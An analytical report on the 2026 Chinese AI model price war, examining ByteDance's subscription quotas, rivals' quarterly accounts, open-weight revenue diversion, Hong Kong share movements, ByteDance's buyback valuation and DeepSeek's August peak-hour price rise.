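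ByteDance limits this risk with quotas. The 68 yuan plan includes at least five times the free allowance for office tasks and other demanding features, according to 林 (2026), in *豆包专业版来了，Seed 2.1如何落到真实流程里？*. For office tasks, free users get the cheaper Turbo model and subscribers get Pro. Those who need more can buy extra credits, so some of the heaviest use brings in more revenue. The commentator 野生编辑部 found the free allowance for office tasks too small to be much use, which suggests ByteDance was controlling costs quite strictly.

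People with knowledge of the business also told 晚点 that subscriptions to ByteDance's AI tools were a tiny part of its total AI revenue. Heavy subscribers could make these products unprofitable without reducing the overall margin much, at least until far more people subscribe.

Lark could change that, because most of its new customers also buy its AI features. A company that buys chat, documents and AI as a package does not see a price per token, so it cannot easily compare the AI part with DeepSeek's API. But if the package has a fixed price, ByteDance pays for the extra computing when employees give agents long jobs. Bundling protects the margin from competitors' prices only if ByteDance also sets usage quotas and adjusts them as customers' use changes.

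## What do the accounts of ByteDance's rivals show?

The first accounts to cover August 2026 show little sign that the price war hurt Alibaba's cloud business. Its profit margin rose to 14.5% in the quarter to September. Tencent's gross margin fell by about two percentage points from the previous quarter. MiniMax, which relies on its own models for revenue, had a gross margin of only 17.9% in the first half of the year. Alibaba and Tencent publish no margin for model access alone, so their results are only indirect evidence about token prices.

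### Alibaba's cloud and its AI labs

In the quarter to June, Alibaba began reporting its AI business in two parts. One part runs the cloud and designs chips. The other, AI Labs and Applications, develops the Qwen models and runs the Qwen app and an office agent. The June figures below come from Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), and the September figures come from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

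| Billion yuan | Quarter to June | Quarter to September |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| AI-related products within cloud revenue | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cloud profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| Revenue of AI labs and applications | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Loss of AI labs and applications | 13.9 | 10.5 |
| Cloud profit minus labs' loss | −8.2 | −1.7 |
| Capital spending | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −44.7 | −34.5 |

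Profit here is adjusted EBITA, an operating profit that leaves out share awards to staff, amortisation of intangible assets and some one-off charges. It deducts server depreciation and also overheads. Gross margin leaves out overheads, so the 14.5% cloud margin is not comparable with the gross margin of more than 55% that Volcano Engine reportedly earns on MaaS.

People often think Alibaba can sell its models cheaply because customers who come for Qwen also buy computing, storage and other cloud services, and its results fit that idea. Revenue from AI-related products doubled in six months, from 9.0 billion yuan in the March quarter, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026). Between the June and September quarters, cloud revenue grew by 12.5 billion yuan and cloud profit by 3.2 billion, so Alibaba kept about 26% of the additional revenue as profit. In 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*,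 chief financial officer Toby Xu credits "high-quality" revenue for the higher margin.

Cheap models may have had little to do with it, though. Alibaba Cloud had raised its prices for AI computing in March, and a shortage of computing power benefits companies that own servers. 饶 reports that demand came from AI labs training and running models, and from carmakers, banks and biotechnology companies. Alibaba can therefore earn money from the boom in token use even when customers run another company's model.

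The labs' results look much worse, with a loss of about 2.4 yuan for every yuan of revenue in the September quarter, down from 4.2 yuan in the June quarter. Alibaba attributed the losses to spending on AI capabilities and the cost of answering requests in the Qwen app, whose basic features are free. A price cut by DeepSeek would not directly increase either cost. Sales of model access through Alibaba Cloud probably count as cloud revenue, while the labs bear much of the cost of developing the models, so neither the cloud results nor the labs' results alone show how profitable it is to sell Qwen.

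The combined result for Alibaba's cloud and labs is more informative than the separate ones, because any payment from the labs to the cloud for computing cancels out. The combined loss fell from 8.2 billion yuan to 1.7 billion. By September the cloud was earning nearly enough to pay for the labs, even though Alibaba did not change its Chinese token prices when it launched Qwen3.8-Max in August.

Alibaba's overall profit is less informative. Adjusted EBITA rose 260% from a year earlier, but 凤凰网 attributes the increase mainly to a food delivery war that cost the company 35 billion yuan in the same quarter of 2025.

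### The bill for Alibaba's servers

Alibaba spent 118.2 billion yuan on equipment and other capital items in the two quarters, and had not yet deducted most of that from its profit. If it spreads the whole cost evenly over five years, the expense will be 5.9 billion yuan a quarter, or two thirds of the cloud unit's September-quarter profit. Alibaba needs more cloud revenue to keep its margin steady as it records these charges.

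Part of the higher spending also went on more expensive chip components. In the June quarter, cash from Alibaba's operations covered only about a third of its capital spending. Alibaba could afford the shortfall for some time, because it had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June and raised another HK$80 billion by selling new shares in August.

饶 reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicted that AI computing would earn back its cost within three years. Equipment that pays for itself in three years and lasts five brings in about 1.7 times its cost, a gross margin of around 40% before power and other costs. That is at the top of the 20% to 40% range UBS estimated for Chinese APIs, but far below what DeepSeek's ten-month target implies. Wu's figure covers computing in general, including servers that customers rent to run their own software.

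He also kept his target of a 20% profit margin for the cloud business by 2030, with more than $100 billion in revenue from outside customers. But he cut his forecast for cloud growth over the next year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. He blamed uncertain supplies and new export controls on computing power, not cheaper competitors. Alibaba does not expect its cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

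### Tencent and Baidu

Tencent also has a cloud business, but it earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments. The table uses Tencent's results announcement for the quarter to September 2026. The March quarter figures are the nine-month totals minus the June and September quarters.

| Quarter to | Revenue (billion yuan) | Gross margin | Adjusted operating profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
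| March 2026 | 196.5 | 56.6% | 75.6 |
| June 2026 | 204.8 | 57.8% | 75.6 |
| September 2026 | 207.3 | 55.9% | 68.1 |

Tencent would have earned about 4 billion yuan more gross profit in the September quarter if its gross margin had stayed at the June-quarter level. AI could explain some of the fall in margin, but so could a change in the mix of games and other products. The margin was 56.4% a year earlier, so it changed little over the year.

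Tencent's general and administrative costs, which include research and development, rose by 9.8 billion yuan from a year earlier, while gross profit rose by only 7.1 billion. As a result, adjusted operating profit fell by 6%.

Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, had more than ten million daily users by November, and they consumed more than 100 trillion tokens a day, or roughly ten million each. At that volume, every 0.1 yuan that Tencent spends to serve a million tokens would add about 0.9 billion yuan to its quarterly costs. Most of the tokens are probably cached, as is usual for agents, so each may cost very little. Tencent also says its new Hy4 flash model greatly reduces the cost of running AI.

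Tencent does not report cloud revenue separately. Revenue from the division that includes cloud and payments grew by 9% to 63.7 billion yuan. Tencent says cloud growth accelerated because of WorkBuddy and because it devoted more computing power to MaaS and AI chip rental. If more computing power was enough to increase sales, a shortage of it had been limiting growth, and Tencent had little reason to cut prices to attract more customers.

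Tencent's capital spending reached 81.4 billion yuan in the quarter, up 527% from a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026). That was more than Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the quarter. The total covers offices, land-use rights and intellectual property as well as data centres, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). An article on 凤凰网 gives 65.1 billion yuan, which is Tencent's net profit for the quarter, apparently by mistake.

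The spending pushed Tencent's free cash flow below zero, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*. 韦 (2026) reports in *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* that large advance payments for computing power contributed. Tencent pays this cash upfront but records the expense only when it uses the computing power, so the September-quarter margin does not yet reflect these payments.

Baidu's AI business is smaller than Alibaba's but was growing quickly at the start of the year. Xinhua reports that Baidu's AI revenue was 13.6 billion yuan in the March quarter. Cloud infrastructure accounted for 8.8 billion yuan of that, up 79% from a year earlier, while Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 38% to 41.6 billion yuan. These figures are a weak guide to how well Baidu could withstand lower token prices, because they predate the price cuts of May and June and Baidu's AI revenue includes more than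 language models.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax have no large cloud business to offset low model prices, which can leave them little room to cut. MiniMax's accounts for the six months to June show a gross margin of 17.9%. At that margin, a 10% fall in its average price would more than halve its gross profit if sales volume and costs stayed the same. At the 55% margin reported for Volcano Engine, the same price cut would reduce gross profit by only 18%.

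A higher margin alone would not make MiniMax profitable. Even at a 55% margin, it would need about 4.6 times as much revenue to cover its research and development spending. Its total loss was about $3.1 per dollar of revenue, similar to the loss rate at Alibaba's AI labs. The comparison is rough because MiniMax's total loss and Alibaba's adjusted EBITA exclude different items. Still, both companies spent far more on AI models and apps than they earned from them, and only Alibaba had other businesses large enough to cover the difference.

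MiniMax's accounts also combine apps, video and language models, and they end before DeepSeek released the new V4-Flash. The June discount on M3 affected at most a few weeks of sales in the period. The 17.9% margin is therefore better evidence of MiniMax's position before the August releases than of the damage they did.

Zhipu, by contrast, raised its prices by 83%, and its API calls grew 400% in the first quarter. Together, these changes would have increased API revenue about ninefold if the average call used the same number of tokens. A seller with a 20% gross margin that raised prices by 83% would increase its margin to 56% if its serving cost per token stayed the same. But Zhipu's costs were probably rising, because it needed more computing power.

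By July Zhipu's annualised revenue was about $1 billion, more than four times MiniMax's annualised revenue in the first half. Zhipu's experience shows that a specialist can charge more if customers value its models enough, at least while computing power is scarce. But both companies rely on their models, which leaves them more exposed if that changes. ByteDance is more like Alibaba because it has its own cloud and a large business outside AI.

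### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Moonshot do not publish accounts, so the only figures are outside estimates. If DeepSeek earned the 82.9% gross margin reported by The Information on the 2.7 to 3.4 billion yuan of annualised revenue estimated by 野生编辑部, its annual gross profit would be about 2.2 to 2.8 billion yuan. That is impressive for such a cheap provider, but it is only about a quarter of what Alibaba's AI labs lost in the September quarter alone, and it is not enough to pay for the most expensive training. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models".

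DeepSeek can therefore put pressure on larger companies' prices even though it cannot match their spending. The same commentator put Moonshot's annualised revenue at about 2 billion yuan, but there is no comparable estimate of its margin. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model costs much more per task than V4-Flash, but it may also cost more to run, so the higher price does not necessarily mean a higher margin.

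### How open weights divert revenue

Developers of open-weight models don't collect all the money customers spend on them. On OpenRouter, outside companies handled about 75% of the tokens customers sent to Zhipu's GLM-5 in the 24 hours before 16 September, and about 70% of those sent to DeepSeek's V4-Pro. EconoTimes reported these figures from OpenRouter's data in November. Eight companies offered GLM-5 on OpenRouter.

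Suppose customers use 100 million GLM-5 tokens on OpenRouter. Zhipu is paid for about 25 million, and other hosts are paid for the other 75 million. If all of the other hosts' customers would have used Zhipu's own service had the weights been closed, Zhipu lost three quarters of its potential sales there by publishing them. If only half of that 75 million would have moved to Zhipu, it would have sold 62.5 million tokens, two and a half times as many as it did.

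When Zhipu doesn't have enough chips to meet demand, an outside host may be serving customers that Zhipu would have had to turn away. Open weights can also introduce the model to customers who later buy from Zhipu directly. The lost revenue is therefore smaller than the 75% suggests.

The same percentage is not a reliable estimate for Zhipu's total sales. OpenRouter is built for developers who want to switch between models and hosts, so outside providers probably do better there than among Chinese companies with direct contracts. The figure also covers only one day's traffic, and GLM-5 was an older model by September because Zhipu had released GLM-5.2.

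Most of V4-Pro's traffic on OpenRouter went to providers other than DeepSeek in September, despite the price cut in May. This suggests that a low price does not keep customers on the developer's own service. Some customers may want servers outside China, faster answers or spare capacity at busy times. Doubao's weights are closed, so ByteDance avoids this problem.

### What $139 billion of capital spending says about margins

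In September, the research firm Rhodium Group forecast that 13 listed Chinese companies would spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Revenue from their AI labs would cover less than 8% of that spending.

Rhodium also estimated that all of China's AI models brought in about $10.7 billion in annual recurring revenue. That is 7.7% of $139 billion, so it may be the revenue figure behind the comparison. If so, the comparison would count ByteDance's $4 billion in revenue but not its spending, since the company is unlisted. Leaving ByteDance out entirely lowers the share to about 5%. Keeping its revenue and adding its planned capital spending of more than 200 billion yuan gives about 6%.

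The revenue may also include more than model sales. Rhodium's total is close to the $11 billion estimate for six Chinese companies in EconoTimes, and may be the same estimate. The EconoTimes figures for ByteDance and Alibaba include cloud computing and other related businesses.

The 8% compares one year's revenue with the cost of equipment that will last for several years, so it is not a profit margin. If the companies write off the $139 billion over five years, the annual expense will be about $28 billion, and $10.7 billion of revenue would cover 38% of it. Companies also earn money from much of the equipment by renting it to cloud customers or using it to improve advertising. Alibaba's cloud business alone took in 61 billion yuan (about $9 billion) in the September quarter.

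A provider buying servers for future customers could earn an 80% gross margin on every token it sold and still have revenue far below its capital spending. But depreciation on that spending will affect margins later, and as it rises, providers will have to sell many more tokens, charge more for them or use their equipment more efficiently. Rhodium expects spending to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2027, which would add to annual depreciation before companies have finished writing off what they bought in 2026.

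Rhodium's main concern is whether Chinese companies can keep paying for this. Logan Wright, one of the report's authors, told The New York Times that limits on financing would probably matter more in the long run than American chip controls. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all had negative cash flow by November, the newspaper reported. Like ByteDance, they can still draw on savings, loans and other businesses. Zhipu and MiniMax have far fewer such resources and depend more on investors to fund their losses.

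## How did Chinese technology shares react?

Chinese technology shares did not react consistently to the price war. Alibaba rose 7% on 3 August, the day it launched Qwen3.8-Max. MiniMax and Zhipu, which sell little besides AI models, jumped after DeepSeek announced it would raise prices, but fell sharply later in August. Chinese AI shares also crashed in the autumn, but that decline mainly hit chipmakers and equipment suppliers and had begun a month before the August releases. ByteDance is not publicly listed, but in November it offered to buy back stock from investors at a price 20% higher than a year earlier.

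### Hong Kong share prices in August

The Hang Seng Tech Index tracks large technology companies listed in Hong Kong, such as Alibaba and Tencent. The closing figures below come from daily market reports by the Chinese news services 钛媒体, 中新经纬 and 金融界. These reports often use phrases such as "more than 7%", so the whole numbers in the table are approximate.

| Date in 2026 | Hang Seng Tech Index | Alibaba | MiniMax | Zhipu |
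|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | +0.96% | +7.01% | +7% | −5% |
| 4 August | +0.21% | Up | −6% | Up |
| 5 August | About +1% | – | – | – |
| 6 August | −2.28% | −2.89% | +17% | +4% |
| 7 August, late morning | – | – | +22% | +16% |
| 14 August | −1.77% | −1.64% | −12% | −3% |
| 18 August | −0.9% | – | −4% | −13% |
| 21 August, early afternoon | – | – | +11% | – |
| 24 August | −3.61% | −8% | −10% | −10% |

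The figures for 7 August come from 每日经济新闻's *大模型双雄，大涨！MINIMAX涨22.34%，智谱涨16.28%* (2026), and the one for 21 August comes from its *MINIMAX-W港股涨超10%* (2026). All were taken during the trading day, so the shares may have closed at different levels. The index fell only 0.6% over the five trading days from 7 to 13 August.

### Separating a company's move from the market's

A share often rises or falls because the whole market does. The simplest way to find the part that is specific to one company is to subtract the index's return:

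company-specific return = share's return − index's return.

If a share falls 3% on a day when the index falls 2%, only 1 percentage point of the fall is specific to the company. For 3 and 14 August the results are as follows:

| Company | 3 August: return | 3 August: minus the index | 14 August: return | 14 August: minus the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | +7.01% | +6.05 points | −1.64% | +0.13 points |
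| Tencent | +3% | About +2 points | −0.23% | +1.54 points |
| MiniMax | +7% | About +6 points | −12% | About −10 points |
| Zhipu | −5% | About −6 points | −3% | About −1 point |

Most of Alibaba's gain on 3 August was specific to the company. On 14 August its shares fell almost exactly as much as the index, so the market's decline is enough to explain the fall. Nearly all of MiniMax's fall was specific to MiniMax.

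This method assumes that every share moves one-for-one with the index, but shares in young companies usually swing more. If Zhipu typically moves twice as much as the index, a 1.77% fall in the index would go with a fall of about 3.5% in Zhipu. The index's fall would then also account for Zhipu's drop on 14 August. MiniMax would still have fallen about 8 percentage points more than expected.

One large company can also distort the index. JD.com fell 10.41% on 14 August, around the time it published its half-year results. If it made up 7% of the index, it would account for about 0.7 percentage points of the 1.77% fall, even though an online retailer's results have little to do with the price of AI models.

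Subtracting the index also removes any effect the price war had on all the large companies at once. If investors had marked down Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together because models were getting cheaper, the index would have fallen too, and the calculation would count the damage as an ordinary market move.

### The launch of Qwen3.8-Max

DeepSeek released the new V4-Flash on Friday 31 July. On the next trading day, 3 August, Zhipu's shares fell but MiniMax's rose by more than 7%. These are the two listed companies that specialise in models, and both should have fallen if investors had mainly feared DeepSeek's low price.

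MiniMax published the weights of H3, a model that generates video, and several Chinese chipmakers announced the same day that their chips could run it. The brokerage Guosheng Securities said this could lower the cost of using the model, according to 券商中国's *重要调整，今日生效，盘中大涨超20%，AI龙头股异动* (2026).

Alibaba's shares probably rose more because of quality than price, since the company charged Chinese customers the same for Qwen3.8-Max as for its previous model. In a commentary, 每日经济新闻 attributed the rise to the model's high ranking on Arena and the launch of Qwen Office, Alibaba's workplace agent, on the same day. It also said Tencent's shares had recovered earlier partly because users liked the company's own agent, WorkBuddy.

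Alibaba's shares had also been rising before 3 August. They were already about 33% above a recent low of HK$88.65, and closed that day more than 42% above it.

Part of the rise reflected a wider move into Hong Kong's internet groups. Tencent and Baidu both gained about 3% on the day. China Economic Review's *Stock market review* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's Hang Seng Index rose 3.18% in the week to 3 August, while the main index in Shenzhen, where many AI suppliers are listed, fell about 5%. The review suggests that investors had come to prefer companies with proven earnings to the manufacturers supplying the AI boom.

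The next day, MiniMax fell more than 6%, to near its pre-launch level, while Zhipu rose. Chip and hardware shares rose strongly, and the index barely moved. The reversal was so quick that investors probably had no settled view of how the new models would affect either company.

### DeepSeek announces a price rise

On 6 August DeepSeek said it would soon raise its API prices substantially. MiniMax closed up more than 17% and Zhipu more than 4%, although the index fell 2.28%. The price war may explain these gains, since rivals are under less pressure to cut their own prices if the cheapest seller charges more.

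MiniMax's rise on 6 August, however, had another possible explanation. That day the company joined Stock Connect, which lets mainland investors buy selected Hong Kong shares, as 财新网's *MiniMax今起纳入港股通 盘间涨幅最高22.77%* (2026) reported. The new buyers were welcome because restrictions on selling more than 48% of MiniMax's shares had ended in July, and the price had fallen 18% on the first day. It is impossible to tell how much of the August rise came from Stock Connect and how much from DeepSeek.

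The fall in the index had a different cause, since memory and chip shares led the losses. A fund designed to double the daily moves of SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chipmaker, fell more than 19%, which implies that SK Hynix itself fell nearly 10%. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC fell almost 4%. Alibaba fell 2.89%, only slightly more than the index.

The next morning Zhipu was up another 16% and MiniMax another 22%. 每日经济新闻 cited market analysts who saw DeepSeek's plan as a sign that Chinese AI companies would compete less on low prices and more on capability, cost and their ability to earn money. Goldman Sachs had recently raised its forecast for the combined annualised revenue of Chinese AI models at the end of 2026 from $10 billion to $13 billion.

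Zhipu's jump is the best evidence from August that DeepSeek's prices mattered to investors in other model companies, because it came the morning after the announcement and Zhipu, unlike MiniMax, had not just joined Stock Connect. By late morning on 7 August, Zhipu's shares were about 21% above their 5 August close, and MiniMax's were about 43% above theirs.

### The falls of 14, 18 and 24 August

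MiniMax shares fell more than 12% and Zhipu shares more than 3% on 14 August, the day after DeepSeek's price rise was in the news again. The falls were surprising because higher prices at DeepSeek should help its rivals. The most likely explanation is that investors had known about the price rise for a week and had already bought shares in those rivals. Some may then have sold to take their profits, or because they had hoped for a larger increase.

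Two releases by competitors that week could also have worried MiniMax's shareholders. On 13 August Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, and DeepSeek opened a preview of Harness, its software for running agents.

Brokers gave broader explanations, which 金融界 summarised. Huatai Securities said the recent rally had depended on investors buying back Hong Kong shares to close their bets against them, and that this buying was running out. It also pointed to high interest rates on long-term American government debt. China Securities described the rally as a rebound from very low prices rather than the start of a lasting recovery.

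Interest rates most affect the value of companies whose profits lie far in the future. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today. At 6%, it is worth about $56, or 9% less. For a profit due in one year, the same change in rates lowers the value by only 1%. MiniMax, which was losing about three times its revenue, is an extreme example of a company that investors value for distant profits.

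On 18 August, a day after DeepSeek's higher prices took effect, Zhipu fell more than 13%. The index lost 0.9%, so about 12 percentage points of the fall were specific to Zhipu. 钛媒体 also reported falls of 6% to 8% in several chip and circuit-board companies but gave no reason for Zhipu's much larger drop. A price war doesn't explain this fall either, because DeepSeek had just become more expensive.

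MiniMax still held about half of its early August gain on 20 August. Its shares rose from about HK$254 on 5 August to HK$364 on the morning of 7 August, and their price on 21 August implies a close of about HK$310 the day before.

The index fell most on 24 August. Alibaba lost more than 8%, at least 4 percentage points more than the index, and MiniMax and Zhipu each lost more than 10%. Business Standard's *China stocks fall as tech shares come under pressure* (2026) attributes that day's selling of technology shares to concern about fundraising plans by Alibaba and the memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. Investors were also cautious before a busy week of company results.

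When a company sells new shares, it divides its future profits among more owners. Alibaba needed the money mainly because it was spending far more on AI equipment than the cash its business generated. Cheaper tokens could make that gap harder to close, but the size of Alibaba's investment was the more immediate problem. Chip shares also fell heavily, with SMIC down nearly 8%, so the selling went well beyond companies that set AI model prices.

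### Why a cheap model can help its maker and hurt other sellers

A low price can increase the total profit of a company that sells other things to the same customers. Take the earlier example of a provider that charges 10 yuan for tokens that cost 6 yuan to serve, and suppose each customer also buys 20 yuan of other cloud services, on which the provider keeps 4 yuan. It then cuts the token price to 7 yuan and attracts twice as many customers:

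| Seller | Profit before the cut | Profit after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that cuts its price and doubles its customers | 4 + 4 = 8 yuan | 2 + 8 = 10 yuan |
| Model company that cuts its price and doubles its customers | 4 yuan | 2 yuan |
| Model company that matches the cut but gains no customers | 4 yuan | 1 yuan |

The cloud company earns 25% more even though its profit on tokens has halved. The model company has nothing else to sell, so its profit halves even if it attracts as many new customers. A rival that has to match the price just to keep its customers loses three quarters of its profit. The cloud company's advantage depends on the new customers also buying its other services, and on having enough servers for them.

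Investors may therefore see a strong, affordable Qwen model as good for Alibaba and bad for Zhipu. The two companies' share moves on 3 August are consistent with this, but MiniMax's rise shows how easily other news can hide the effect.

High valuations made the specialists more sensitive to such news. On the afternoon of 6 August, Zhipu was worth HK$509.4 billion (about $65 billion) and MiniMax HK$106.6 billion (about $14 billion), according to 券商中国. Those values were roughly 65 times Zhipu's annualised revenue in July and 59 times MiniMax's annualised first-half revenue. Investors who pay such multiples are betting on many years of growth, so a small change in the prices they expect these companies to charge in 2030 can matter more to their valuations than the current year's profit.

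Some brokers argued that low prices could help the whole Chinese industry. Bohai Securities said that open-weight models might attract foreign companies that were using closed ones, and cited V4-Flash as an example of good value. If so, Chinese companies could all gain customers even while they undercut one another. Providers with spare computing power would benefit more than those already struggling to serve their customers.

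### The autumn fall in Chinese AI shares

The heaviest losses of 2026 were on the mainland. The STAR50, an index of leading chip and AI companies listed in Shanghai, fell 40% in less than four months and lost about $480 billion in market value, according to *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis in The Straits Times. China's broader index of large companies fell about 20% from its June high, while the American Nasdaq was only 6% below its record.

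Suppliers of AI hardware fared worst:

| Company | Business | Fall by late October |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink | Optical parts for data centres | About 60% from highs in June and July |
| MetaX and Moore Threads | AI chips | About half since July |
| Unitree | Robots | About half since its listing in August |
| CXMT | Memory chips | More than a quarter in a month |

Reuters found no obvious trigger for the fall. Traders blamed high share prices, tax bills and the risk that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Innolight and Eoptolink fell partly because Washington was moving towards such a ban. Investors also worried about demand for AI and about Chinese export controls. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026) also cites worldwide pressure from an oil price above $111 a barrel and interest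 rates of nearly 5% on ten-year American government debt.

The timing of the STAR50's fall makes it hard to blame cheap models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026) reports that the index rose about 75% between April and June and peaked on 30 June. It rose through the price cuts of May and June and began to fall a month before DeepSeek released the new V4-Flash. The index also consists mainly of chipmakers and other hardware companies, while Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax trade in Hong Kong.

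A cheap model can still hurt hardware makers if investors conclude that AI will need fewer chips. DeepSeek's models did so in early 2025, setting off a fall in technology shares worldwide and raising doubts about how much American companies were spending, as Gulf Times notes. That explanation is weaker for the autumn of 2026, because computing power was scarce in China and Tencent was spending far more on it. Tencent's capital spending rose 176% from a year earlier in the June quarter, according to 金融界, and 527% in the September quarter.

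High valuations better explain the fall. The STAR50's 40% drop mostly undid a 75% rise over the previous three months, leaving the index about 5% above where it started. Reuters reported that the index had traded at nearly 250 times its companies' profits from the previous year, and still traded at about 100 times after the fall. ChinaTechNews.com put it at more than 80 times expected profits at the peak. Investors were apparently counting on profits to roughly triple, and stood to lose a lot if growth was good but fell short of that.

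The same figures suggest that profits kept growing during the crash. If the index fell 40% while its ratio of price to past profits fell 60%, profits must have risen by about half. That estimate is rough, because the two peaks may not have been on the same day and the companies in the index change. But it suggests that lower expectations contributed more to the crash than any fall in earnings already reported.

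Reuters quoted Wang Zhuo, a fund manager in Shanghai, as saying that chipmakers and AI suppliers "will eventually end up in a price war" like other Chinese manufacturers. His prediction was about hardware prices, not the existing competition over tokens.

The crash could still affect token prices by making it harder to raise money. Hong Hao, a fund manager in Hong Kong, expected the crash to stop many companies from listing. DeepSeek was reportedly preparing for a possible listing of its own in August. Companies that cannot sell shares on good terms have less cash to cover losses from low prices, and may have to charge more.

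### What ByteDance is worth

ByteDance's shares trade only privately, so its value is known only from occasional deals. In November, ByteDance planned to buy back up to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $400 billion, as The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* first reported. The offer was $241.35 per share, up from $200.41 a year earlier.

That 20% rise suggests that the price war had not seriously damaged ByteDance's value. But the rise covers a whole year, and growth in TikTok and ByteDance's other businesses could have hidden a fall in the expected value of its AI products. The buyback also covers at most 1.5% of the company, at a price ByteDance set itself.

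Other investors had paid more for ByteDance shares. *字节跳动4000亿估值回购*, 钛媒体's commentary on the offer, notes that the investment firm General Atlantic sold shares in February at a valuation of $550 billion, and that private trades in June reportedly valued the company at more than $600 billion. It attributes these higher prices to a shortage of shares and buyers' fear of missing out, and argues that ByteDance deliberately set a cautious price because AI spending was reducing its profit margin. The lower offer therefore does not show that ByteDance lost a third of its value between June and November.

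At $400 billion, ByteDance was worth about ten times its annualised profit for the first half of 2026. That was cautious compared with Zhipu's valuation. If investors valued ByteDance's $4 billion of annualised AI revenue at 65 times, Zhipu's multiple in August, the AI business would be worth $260 billion. That would leave only $140 billion for the rest of a group that earns about $40 billion a year. Either the buyback price was low, or ByteDance's shareholders valued each dollar of AI revenue much less than Zhipu's shareholders did.

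Banks were also willing to lend to ByteDance after the August releases. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company sought $20 billion but borrowed $29.6 billion, and paid less for the loan than before. The loan is weak evidence about the margin on Doubao, because lenders only need the group as a whole to earn enough to repay them.

ByteDance's AI business may eventually get its own valuation. The Business Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026) reports that the company told shareholders it planned to offer staff in its AI division 300 million shares that track the value of that business alone. ByteDance also proposed delaying its deadline to either go public or let outside shareholders sell back their entire stakes by four years, to December 2030.

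## Why did some prices rise again, and where do they stand now?

DeepSeek raised its prices on 17 August 2026, probably because it was short of computing power during working hours and because its models had improved. It cut them again in September, after releasing a model that was cheaper to run, but most customers still paid more than in July. Moonshot tried to earn more by asking large companies that host its open-weight model for a share of their revenue. American companies were cutting their prices in the same weeks.

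### DeepSeek's August price rise

DeepSeek had planned a smaller increase. At the end of June it announced that it would double its prices in busy hours and leave them unchanged at other times. This would have raised V4-Pro's busy-hour output price to $1.77 (12 yuan) per million tokens (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). On 5 August Zieminski found the plan still on DeepSeek's website, with no start date.

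The notice of 13 August went much further. DeepSeek raised its prices at all hours and then doubled the new prices from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. These are the prices in yuan per million tokens:

| Model and type of token | July | Off-peak from 17 August | Peak from 17 August | Peak compared with July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, new input | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 times |
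| V4-Flash, cached input | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 times |
| V4-Flash, output | 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 times |
| V4-Pro, new input | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 3 times |
| V4-Pro, cached input | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 12 times |
| V4-Pro, output | 6 | 13.5 | 27 | 4.5 times |

The dollar prices on DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page rose by similar proportions. In its notice, DeepSeek (2026) described the off-peak rates as 50% lower than the peak rates, but a before-and-after table by the reseller APIYI (2026) shows that the off-peak rates were still well above the old prices.

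The increase brought V4-Pro's peak price close to that of ByteDance's main model, Doubao 2.1 Pro. In July, the sample request of just under 50,000 tokens cost about 0.030 yuan on V4-Pro and 0.116 yuan on Doubao. From 17 August, it cost 0.103 yuan on V4-Pro at peak times, only 11% less than on Doubao. New input cost more on V4-Pro than on Doubao, at 9 yuan compared with 6.

### How peak pricing earns more from the same chips

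A provider needs enough chips for its busiest hours, but many of them are nearly idle at night. If a price difference leads customers to move work that can wait to quieter hours, the same chips process more tokens and each token costs less to serve. 金融界's *DeepSeek宣布大幅降价* (2026) describes this as demand-side management.

Suppose a provider's servers can process 100 batches of tokens in busy hours and 100 in quiet hours. Customers want 130 batches in busy hours and 40 in quiet ones. At 1 yuan per batch, the provider turns away 30 batches and takes in 140 yuan. It then doubles the price in busy hours, and 30 batches move to quiet hours. The provider can now process all 170 batches and take in 270 yuan with the same servers.

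Only 30 yuan of the additional income comes from using idle chips, and the other 100 yuan comes from customers who could not wait and paid double. Peak pricing can therefore be profitable even if few customers move their work to quieter hours. In this example, the provider earns more in busy hours than before as long as customers still want more than 50 batches then.

Customers can easily delay some jobs, such as summarising a large archive, but an assistant that office workers use during the day has to run at peak times. Most Chinese business customers therefore can't avoid the higher price for much of their work.

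Peak pricing affects customers abroad less. DeepSeek's peak hours fall at night in New York, so American companies pay the lower price throughout their working day. Journal du Net's *Le prix de votre IA dépend maintenant de l'heure qu'il est* (2026) notes that the schedule splits the French working day in two. In summer, the second peak period runs from 8:00 to 12:00 in Paris, and the afternoon is off-peak.

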